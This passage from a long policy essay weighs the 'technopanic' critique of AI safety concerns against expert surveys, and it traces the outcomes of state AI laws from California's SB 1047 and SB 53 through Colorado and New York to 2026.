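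Thierer also called the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, a "fear-based model" of policymaking. The blueprint was not binding, as he acknowledges, and many of its examples were harms that had already happened. One was a program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which performed worse than its maker claimed and sent staff too many alerts. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, which R Street published, Thierer said that President Biden's executive order on AI treated new services as "guilty until proven innocent". The order required developers of very large models to report their safety test results to the government, but did not require them to get government approval before releasing a model.

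In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) addresses extinction directly. He wants to reserve "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence, and says that applying it to social media can be a form of threat inflation. The complaint is fair, but it does not apply to people who use the word as he recommends, including many who fear advanced AI.

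Thierer writes that precaution is most justifiable when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He does not say whether any one of these is enough or whether the harm must also be highly probable and immediate. Human extinction qualifies on the first reading, but on most estimates extinction caused by AI does not qualify on the second. He does accept that lethal autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation.

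His main opponent in the paper is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who had argued that humanity cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that researchers may discover a technology that would destroy civilisation unless governments had far greater powers to prevent its misuse. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could easily build a nuclear weapon. The remedies he considers range from more careful risk assessment to worldwide surveillance.

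Thierer replies that global surveillance could itself be a catastrophe, that no international body could persuade every country to accept it, and that constant monitoring would discourage useful research. These objections are strong against surveillance but weaker against Bostrom's milder proposals, such as restricting access to key materials, and Thierer says some of those proposals may have merit.

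### Can governments control AI, and did they need to control the bomb?

Much of Thierer's case is that a ban or pause would not work. He argues that computer code is intangible and easy to copy, and that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. His source for the hardware claim is a 2016 article. By 2023, training a model like GPT-4 required thousands of specialised chips that very few companies could make, and the United States had restricted their export to China in October 2022. Thierer's argument is stronger over the longer term, because developers keep finding ways to match earlier models with less computing power, which would make a limit on computing power harder to enforce each year.

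He is also right that countries break or refuse to join arms treaties. More than thirty, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning land mines. But he reports that the world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he concedes that nobody can say how much international agreements contributed. A remedy can also be unworkable even when the fear behind it is justified.

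Thierer exaggerates one of his opponents' proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Thierer writes that Yudkowsky suggested airstrikes "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky's proposal was extreme, but it did not include nuclear strikes.

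Thierer ends with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Thierer, Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end by the close of the century unless the world united under a single government. Neither happened. Russell had also listed a third possible outcome, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, and had allowed for something unforeseeable, but he was still wrong. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* makes a similar argument from failed predictions about mass extinction and oil shortages, and concludes that people should take fears of AI "with a grain of salt".

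Failed predictions of human extinction are poor evidence that the next one will fail, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Near misses are more informative. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The world survived the Cold War partly through luck and partly through precautions, including treaties, inspections and strict controls on nuclear material.

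### The tech panic cycle

The Center for Data Innovation made a more general prediction that the fear would pass. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, divide panics into four stages:

- **Trusting beginnings.** Few people know about the technology until alarmists start to warn of imaginary harms.
- **Rising panic.** Politicians, threatened industries and journalists repeat the warnings until they reach a "height of hysteria".
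- **Deflating fears.** The public uses the technology and finds that many of the fears were unfounded.
- **Moving on.** The technology becomes ordinary and alarmists find a new target.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, in the second stage and asked policymakers to pause any rules aimed at it. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), the press release for the report, said that the panic was in its most volatile stage.

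Their best evidence is a claim that somebody checked and found to be false. Access Now, a digital rights group, had said that Microsoft trained a speech generator by secretly listening to users of its Teams software, but Microsoft had used a public collection of audio recordings. The historical examples cover printed books, recorded sound and film, and include some absurd fears, such as a physician blaming jazz for tooth decay in 1927.

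Other fears in the same history were reasonable, and some faded because people dealt with the problem, as with mobile phone "bill shock". Sound films put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work within a few years, yet Grady and Castro call the fear that recordings would cost musicians their jobs "clearly unfounded" because live music survived. They do accept that the composer John Philip Sousa raised a legitimate issue when he complained that record companies paid composers nothing. Congress gave composers a right to royalties in 1909. In the 1940s the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and ended the ban in return for payments.

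All three historical examples are media that became harmless parts of daily life, so a cycle drawn from them cannot show that a different technology will end the same way. The chart also places generative AI on the rising part of the curve, when the later part had not yet happened.

### The Abundance Institute's primer

The fullest version of the argument came a year later in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which combined Thierer's theory with the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies technology journalism. Their co-author, Taylor Barkley, was the Abundance Institute's director of public policy. They begin by acknowledging that AI can pose real threats, that calling a reaction a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI are levelheaded. They object to rhetoric meant to frighten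 people into extreme measures.

They list four signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic:

- it uses quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end of the world;
- it keeps alluding to films such as *The Terminator* and then sympathises with violence or uprisings against the technology;
- it calls for sweeping intervention, such as surveillance of research, military action or global government;
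- it ignores the drawbacks of its rhetoric and its recommendations.

None of these signs depends on how strong the evidence for a claim is. Anyone who sincerely thought that AI might cause human extinction would have to describe something like the end of the world, and so would show the first sign whether or not they were right. Ignoring drawbacks is a real fault in an argument, but it is absent from two of the most extreme examples. Bostrom admitted that surveillance and global governance carry "huge problems and risks", and Yudkowsky openly stated the risk of nuclear war.

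Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI and a permanent ban on advanced AI in several industries. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Hoel is the best example of deliberate alarm, since he openly wanted people to imagine the worst. But he also believed the danger was real, so his essay would count as threat inflation only if that belief went well beyond the evidence.

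### Motives and media

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues sort those who spread the alarm into two types. "Panic-as-a-Business" describes nonprofit groups that seek money and attention for preventing an AI catastrophe, many of them backed by wealthy donors. "AI Panic Marketing" describes companies that advertise the power of their products by warning how dangerous those products could become. The main example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

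The marketing theory is plausible for some company announcements. In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling it. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the primer appeared. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. These events support the suspicion that the promise was partly for show, but they also suggest that Leike's fear was sincere.

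The two types leave out some important people. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes it unlikely that he was marketing its products. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He may have had mixed motives later, but he was not yet promoting ChatGPT.

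The evidence on the press is better. An essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on the race to build "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. A *Guardian* editor reported that a feature on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Editors therefore have a commercial reason to print frightening stories. Coverage is likely to exaggerate the consensus behind such fears, but readers would still need to find out what researchers believe.

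### How large do experts think the risk is?

In the primer, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accuse others of inflating the existential risk from AI and suggest that talk of doomsday may do more harm than "the real probability of an AI overlord", but they never estimate that probability. They quote Kyunghyun Cho, a researcher at New York University, who called the people warning of doom "a fringe group" within machine learning.

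Surveys available when they wrote suggest otherwise. In 2022 and again in 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The later survey, published in January 2024, had 2,778 respondents. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

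The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists debated these questions with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The superforecasters were far less worried:

| Source and respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022, AI researchers | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
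| AI Impacts, 2023, AI researchers | The same | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or similar, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

These numbers do not measure the danger. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, had also written an essay for the issue of *Time* whose cover announced "the end of humanity". The 2023 respondents also gave inconsistent answers to two similar questions. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116, almost seventy years later.

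The superforecasters' record is also weaker than their title suggests. They gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did so that July. The specialists also underestimated the chance, but by less.

A smaller survey by Severin Field in 2025 found that 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. Sceptics can fairly say that many experts had not studied the argument, but this also makes those experts' reassurance less valuable.

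Kaufmann counts a claim as threat inflation if it goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. AI researchers are not fully disinterested, since their careers depend on the technology, but no better group is available. By this standard, Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom is well outside the usual range. The extinction statement is within it, because it gave no probability and called only for the risk to be given priority. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

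### What the signatories believed

The primer's best evidence about experts comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories of the pause letter in 2023. Most of them did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Many cared more about present problems and signed to slow AI development or start a discussion.

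This is good evidence that signing the letter did not mean believing in impending extinction, and that journalists who assumed it did were mistaken. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues go further, writing that the signatories' concerns "were not centered on 'human extinction' at all", although Struckman and Kupiec found that a few did share the letter's existential focus. They also quote only one of the letter's four questions, the one about nonhuman minds, as its reasoning. This leaves out the questions about propaganda and jobs, which help explain why people with more ordinary worries signed.

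The interviews also weaken the claim that the signatories were panicking, because if many of them were not frightened of extinction, that fear does not explain their support for a pause. The interviews covered only the March letter, so they cannot show what people meant by signing the May statement, which was solely about extinction.

### Rhetoric and law

The case for the primer holds even if the risk is large. Legislators act on what they hear, and a law passed out of fear can remain in force after the fear subsides. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when the enemy was real but the government's response was indefensible. People who believe that everyone may die will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, so their proposals need particularly careful scrutiny.

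Some of the proposals in 2023 were extreme. Hogarth wanted governments to confine the most advanced research to a secure "island" and ban it everywhere else. Bostrom had discussed a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras that would let the authorities watch everyone. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rightly ask how anyone would persuade China to close its supercomputing centres, and warn that a global authority strong enough to enforce such rules could become tyrannical. But they acknowledge that most theorists do not go as far as Bostrom, whose surveillance proposal was a response to dangerous inventions in general. Tracking the chips in large data centres, another idea they criticise, would intrude much less on private life.

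Governments took milder steps. Britain put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce in June 2023, which is the primer's clearest evidence that frightening rhetoric brings influence. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and has never had the power to ban one. The primer also counts nearly 600 AI bills in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. California's SB 1047 addressed catastrophic risks, but many of the others dealt with issues like deepfakes and discrimination. The primer also cites Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which was about privacy.

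Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that the fear of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Existential risk may still crowd out present harms in newspapers and legislatures, where space and time are limited.

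The primer cites the early panic over electricity as a fear that people were wise to ignore. According to the primer, restricting electric power would have done great damage, and people instead came to see its benefits. But officials in New York did act on the fear. After a lineman was electrocuted in front of a crowd in 1889, the city cut down dangerous overhead wires and made companies put their wires underground. These measures reduced the risk of electrocution, and New Yorkers still got electricity.

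They advise policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". This is possible for most risks, though someone has to be hurt first, but for extinction it means never acting. They break this rule themselves by warning against global tyranny, which is also hypothetical. Such a tyranny is still worth guarding against, for the same reason that a small risk of extinction may be.

### Polls before and after the primer

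The primer treats rising public concern as an effect of the panic, but some of its figures need correcting. It says a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed an existential risk to humanity. Reuters reported that they thought AI could threaten civilisation, which is a broader and vaguer claim. The primer describes another 61 percent, from Morning Consult, as "two out of three". It also says that Americans ranked AI lowest for both likelihood and impact in a survey of global risks published in 2019, but then notes that they ranked climate change lower for impact. In the same survey, 12 percent already expected highly advanced AI to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

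The most useful figures come from Monmouth University polls that asked the same question in 2015 and 2023. The share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 percent to about 55 percent. Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter and a day before the *New York Times* published a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which the primer calls a turning point. The events that the primer describes as the panic's escalation therefore cannot have caused this increase, though ChatGPT itself or earlier news stories may have.

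Weiss-Blatt and colleagues borrowed Grady and Castro's chart of the panic cycle and expected the doomsaying to become less dominant. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was still 50 percent in June 2025.

Pew's figures are evidence against the forecast that fear would subside as people grew used to the technology, although Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about extinction, and polls do not measure how often newspapers predict doom. The label of moral panic also fits less well given these figures, since Goode and Ben-Yehuda expected a panic to rise and fade quickly.

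The fact that people remain concerned is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Most respondents have no special knowledge of it, and the commercial incentives that spread a false alarm can also keep it going. People can fear a technology for decades and be harmed by their own caution, as the Japanese reactor closures suggest. They can also use a deadly material for decades with little public alarm, as they did with asbestos.

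## 2024 to 2026: predictions about state AI safety laws and what followed

In February 2024, three months before the Abundance Institute's primer appeared, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models. Opponents warned that it rested on speculation, would end open-source AI and burden start-ups, and could send developers to prison. Each warning concerned particular clauses, several of which Wiener changed before the bill passed in August.

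### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

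The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Crimes that a model committed with little human supervision also counted if they did as much harm. Developers of covered models had duties at several stages:

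- Before training, they had to protect the model from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
- Each year, they had to hire an outside auditor and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance.
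- They had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if a violation had caused injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the AI developer Anthropic had asked for such a limit, which weakened the bill considerably. Developers did not need a licence, but the bill was still anticipatory regulation in Thierer's scheme, like the GDPR.

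### Guarantees and theoretical harms

In June 2024, Thierer signed a letter to the legislature with Taylor Barkley and Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy. They objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle and would require developers to "guarantee", even before training a model, that nobody could misuse it (International Center for Law & Economics, 2024).

The drafts of SB 1047 from the summer of 2024 asked developers for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, which the strong form of precaution would have required. In August, Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury law. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. Brookings suggests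 that false claims that the bill required guarantees contributed to the change, and that the new wording probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable in court.

On 27 August, R Street and seven other organisations asked for a veto in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They acknowledged the amendments but called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They were right that nobody had, but the same objection applies to any bill meant to prevent mass casualties until some have occurred, so it can't be used to tell a good bill of this kind from a bad one.

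The coalition's scientific evidence does not support its argument. The coalition quoted a study's conclusion that language models cannot learn new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. But a harm did not have to threaten humanity's existence to count as critical under the bill. The bill's first example of a critical harm was a person using a model to help make a weapon, which does not require the model to learn anything independently.

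The coalition's better argument was that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating its developers. The chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz added in a letter to Wiener that federal law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks (a16z, 2024). Prosecutors can use those laws to punish an attacker, but the laws do not require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model would help one.

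### Could developers go to jail?

Early drafts of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote that developers could therefore "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was false because, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, perjury requires knowingly lying, and a mistaken prediction about a model is not a lie.

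a16z had a more careful objection. An officer would have to swear to an account of risks that nobody could measure, and lawyers would advise listing every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less useful. That was a sensible reason to drop the perjury clause, and Wiener dropped it in August. The final bill created no new criminal liability.

Wiener called Y Combinator's claim a scare tactic. The claim fits Walton's pattern for a fear appeal, and it had a false premise, as did the case for regulation after the Illinois water pump story. Given Thierer's theory, one would expect such exaggeration from people who want to restrict a technology, but here it came from investors who wanted to prevent a restriction.

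### Open-source models

A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and change the model, and the developer cannot shut down the copies. A duty to be able to shut down every copy would therefore have made open release impossible. The June letter warned of "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

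On 1 July, Wiener wrote that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. A month later, a16z replied that the limit covered only derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, not the covered model itself. The text was ambiguous, so Brookings treats this claim more leniently than the others. Wiener fixed the ambiguity in the final amendments, which limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

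The rule against releasing dangerous models still affected open models. Developers had to consider what others might do to a model after release, and Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, publishing its weights might not have counted as reasonable care.

The letter was thus partly right about the most capable future open models. But the bill would not have affected smaller models, and according to Wiener no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also reports that he cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to open-source developers' concerns. A programmer who spent less than that adapting someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill.

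### Start-ups and relocation

The opponents disagreed about how falling computing costs would affect the bill's coverage. a16z expected the thresholds to cover a large number of start-ups before long. The June letter objected that a competitor could train an equally powerful model six months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation. The letter described the bill more accurately, since a newly trained model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold. This gap was a weakness in the bill, but it would have helped newcomers.

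a16z also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many of them had raised more than $100 million from investors, which is not the same as spending that much on a single model. The firm then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including GPT-4. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, whereas companies had trained these three from scratch.

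The firm correctly wrote that the bill set no cost threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener added the $10 million minimum two weeks later, and no agency could lower it. R Street's coalition still objected that cloud companies negotiate their prices individually, so nobody could say what the "average market price" of computing was. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, although the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate.

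In 2024 an article in Reason that cited Thierer predicted that compliance costs would leave AI development to the largest companies. Companies below the bill's spending thresholds would have had nothing to comply with. The bill might still have affected them indirectly, through the frontier models they rely on, but that is a different and more limited claim.

Several opponents also expected companies to leave California. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. a16z replied that no clause said so, and the final bill's definition of a developer does not mention California. A court might have had to decide how far the law reached. But states commonly regulate products that out-of-state companies sell to their residents, so a developer could not have counted on avoiding the law by moving its headquarters to Texas.

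### Newsom's veto

Chilson also signed an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

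Some of this resembles the technopanic argument. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence, preferred to look at how people use AI, and worried about restricting innovation. But he sided with Wiener on the central question of whether the state should act before a major catastrophe. He wrote that the public "cannot afford to wait" for one, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Under Thierer's rule, the state would generally wait for evidence of actual harm.

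Newsom's main objection also implied that the law should be broader. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a cautious legislator would regulate more developers, including some of the start-ups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. R Street later praised his "forbearance" in *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*. That word fits his decision better than his reasons for it. In a press release from the California State Senate, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

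### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It would have required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and companies that used them to assess their effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite what he called "reservations". According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the law, attempts to rewrite it failed in both the regular and special legislative sessions of 2025, but legislators postponed its start until 30 June 2026.

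Colorado's AI law never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law's diversity provisions violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. According to LawFuel, the legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, as Morrison Foerster (2026) and other law firms reported.

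The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must instead keep records and tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The suit was still pending in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

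The state was still writing the detailed rules that month. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that officials had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objected that the promise was not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

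Colorado's experience gives some support to critics of early regulation. Its legislators wrote detailed duties, spent two years trying to repair them and then abandoned many of them almost unanimously. This fits Dickinson's argument against detailed rules. But the federal government was also trying to have the law struck down, so the vote does not prove that the duties were unworkable. The law's costs also cannot be measured, because it never took effect.

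Colorado isn't a good example of a technopanic either, because discrimination in lending and hiring is a familiar problem. The annual assessments that the state's new law drops might have exposed discrimination, much as ProPublica's records request did in Florida.

### The narrower laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener drew on the group's work for a second bill, SB 53. His office described it in a California State Senate press release as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The state senate approved the bill 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025,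 and it took effect in January 2026.

In a 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the difficulty of timing such laws. Rules based on limited evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 mostly requires companies to supply information, some of which could help resolve that difficulty.

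SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers with less revenue have fewer duties, which include publishing basic information about each new model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

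The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. The final law gave developers until 1 January 2027 to comply.

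| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
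| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, from 2028, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, as SB 1047 would have. In 2024 Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, had predicted that SB 1047 would set a precedent for other states. The bill failed, but he was right that other states would follow California.

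The new laws did not satisfy the libertarian critics. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer wrote that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York were pushing costly rules that "will derail this technological revolution". They objected partly to a few states setting policy for the whole country, which would be a problem even if each law were reasonable. In testimony to Congress in September 2025, Thierer stressed the compliance burden on "Little Tech". That criticism applies to Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary businesses, but not to the main duties in SB 53, which apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

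SB 53 is also close to the disclosure rules that Thierer preferred to restrictions in 2013. A developer can still release any model under SB 53, as long as the developer follows the safety framework it wrote.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 provides a first test of the general prediction that state safety laws would drive AI companies away or halt their work. Neither happened in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their headquarters in California, and the leading developers continued to release frontier models. xAI became part of Texas-based SpaceX, but through a merger. SB 53 cannot show whether the opponents of SB 1047 were right about that bill, because Wiener left out the clauses they had attacked.

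This is weak evidence that the law was harmless. SB 53 also covers developers based elsewhere that do business in California, so moving would not have been an obvious way to avoid it. The law may also have caused smaller losses, such as a delayed product, but nobody can detect them without knowing what the companies would have done if it had not passed. Almost every company that could serve as a comparison is subject to the same law.

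The law's cost is also hard to measure because developers do not have to report what they spend on compliance, but it is probably small for the largest ones. Several published safety policies before the law required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so compliance may be cheap partly because the law requires little. The cost could grow as developers face slightly different rules in New York and Illinois.

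Publishing a framework lets outsiders check whether a developer follows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework did not require them for that model. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own framework would have faced criticism but no specific penalty under California law.

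Open-source AI has also survived. Companies in California continued to publish open models in 2026. But SB 53 does not forbid them to release weights, and many open models use too little computing power for the law to cover them. The year therefore provides almost no evidence of how a ban on unreasonably risky releases, such as the one in SB 1047, would have affected the most capable open models.

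It is too early to judge how well incident reporting works. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. The law defines a reportable incident narrowly, and some categories apply only after someone has been killed or injured. A low count in the summary could mean that the models behaved safely, that the definition left out important failures, or that companies did not report incidents.

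## 2024 to 2026: from opposing AI laws to blocking state laws

SB 1047 failed only because a governor vetoed it, and its opponents could not count on a veto in every state. Thierer had already suggested in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* (R Street, 29 May 2024) that Congress bar new AI-specific rules for some years. The idea relies on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution allows this when Congress legislates within its powers.

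### The learning period

Thierer (2025) presented the proposal to a House working group that April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He preferred that Congress preempt state AI rules comprehensively, but he doubted it could agree on what should replace them. He argued that a moratorium would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to learn which problems needed regulation. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI.

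One of the two precedents he cited, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for special taxes. Congress passed it for three years, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. People who support a moratorium because it would be temporary should worry that it could become permanent too. A similar objection to a six-month pause in AI development was that it might never have ended.

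The other precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which Congress has also extended several times. It limits the federal government's power to regulate the safety of people who choose to fly in private spacecraft. Regulators may still act on a design that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so, and they still license launches to protect people on the ground. Supporters of frontier model rules worry mostly about bystanders, whom the spaceflight law still protects.

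A moratorium would also prevent anyone from seeing how different rules worked in practice, though officials could still watch for harms from unregulated AI. Wildavsky's case for trial and error applies to laws as well as to products, and fifty states can try more rules than one Congress. Thierer answered later in 2025 that state experiments fail when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone.

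### Ten years in the budget bill

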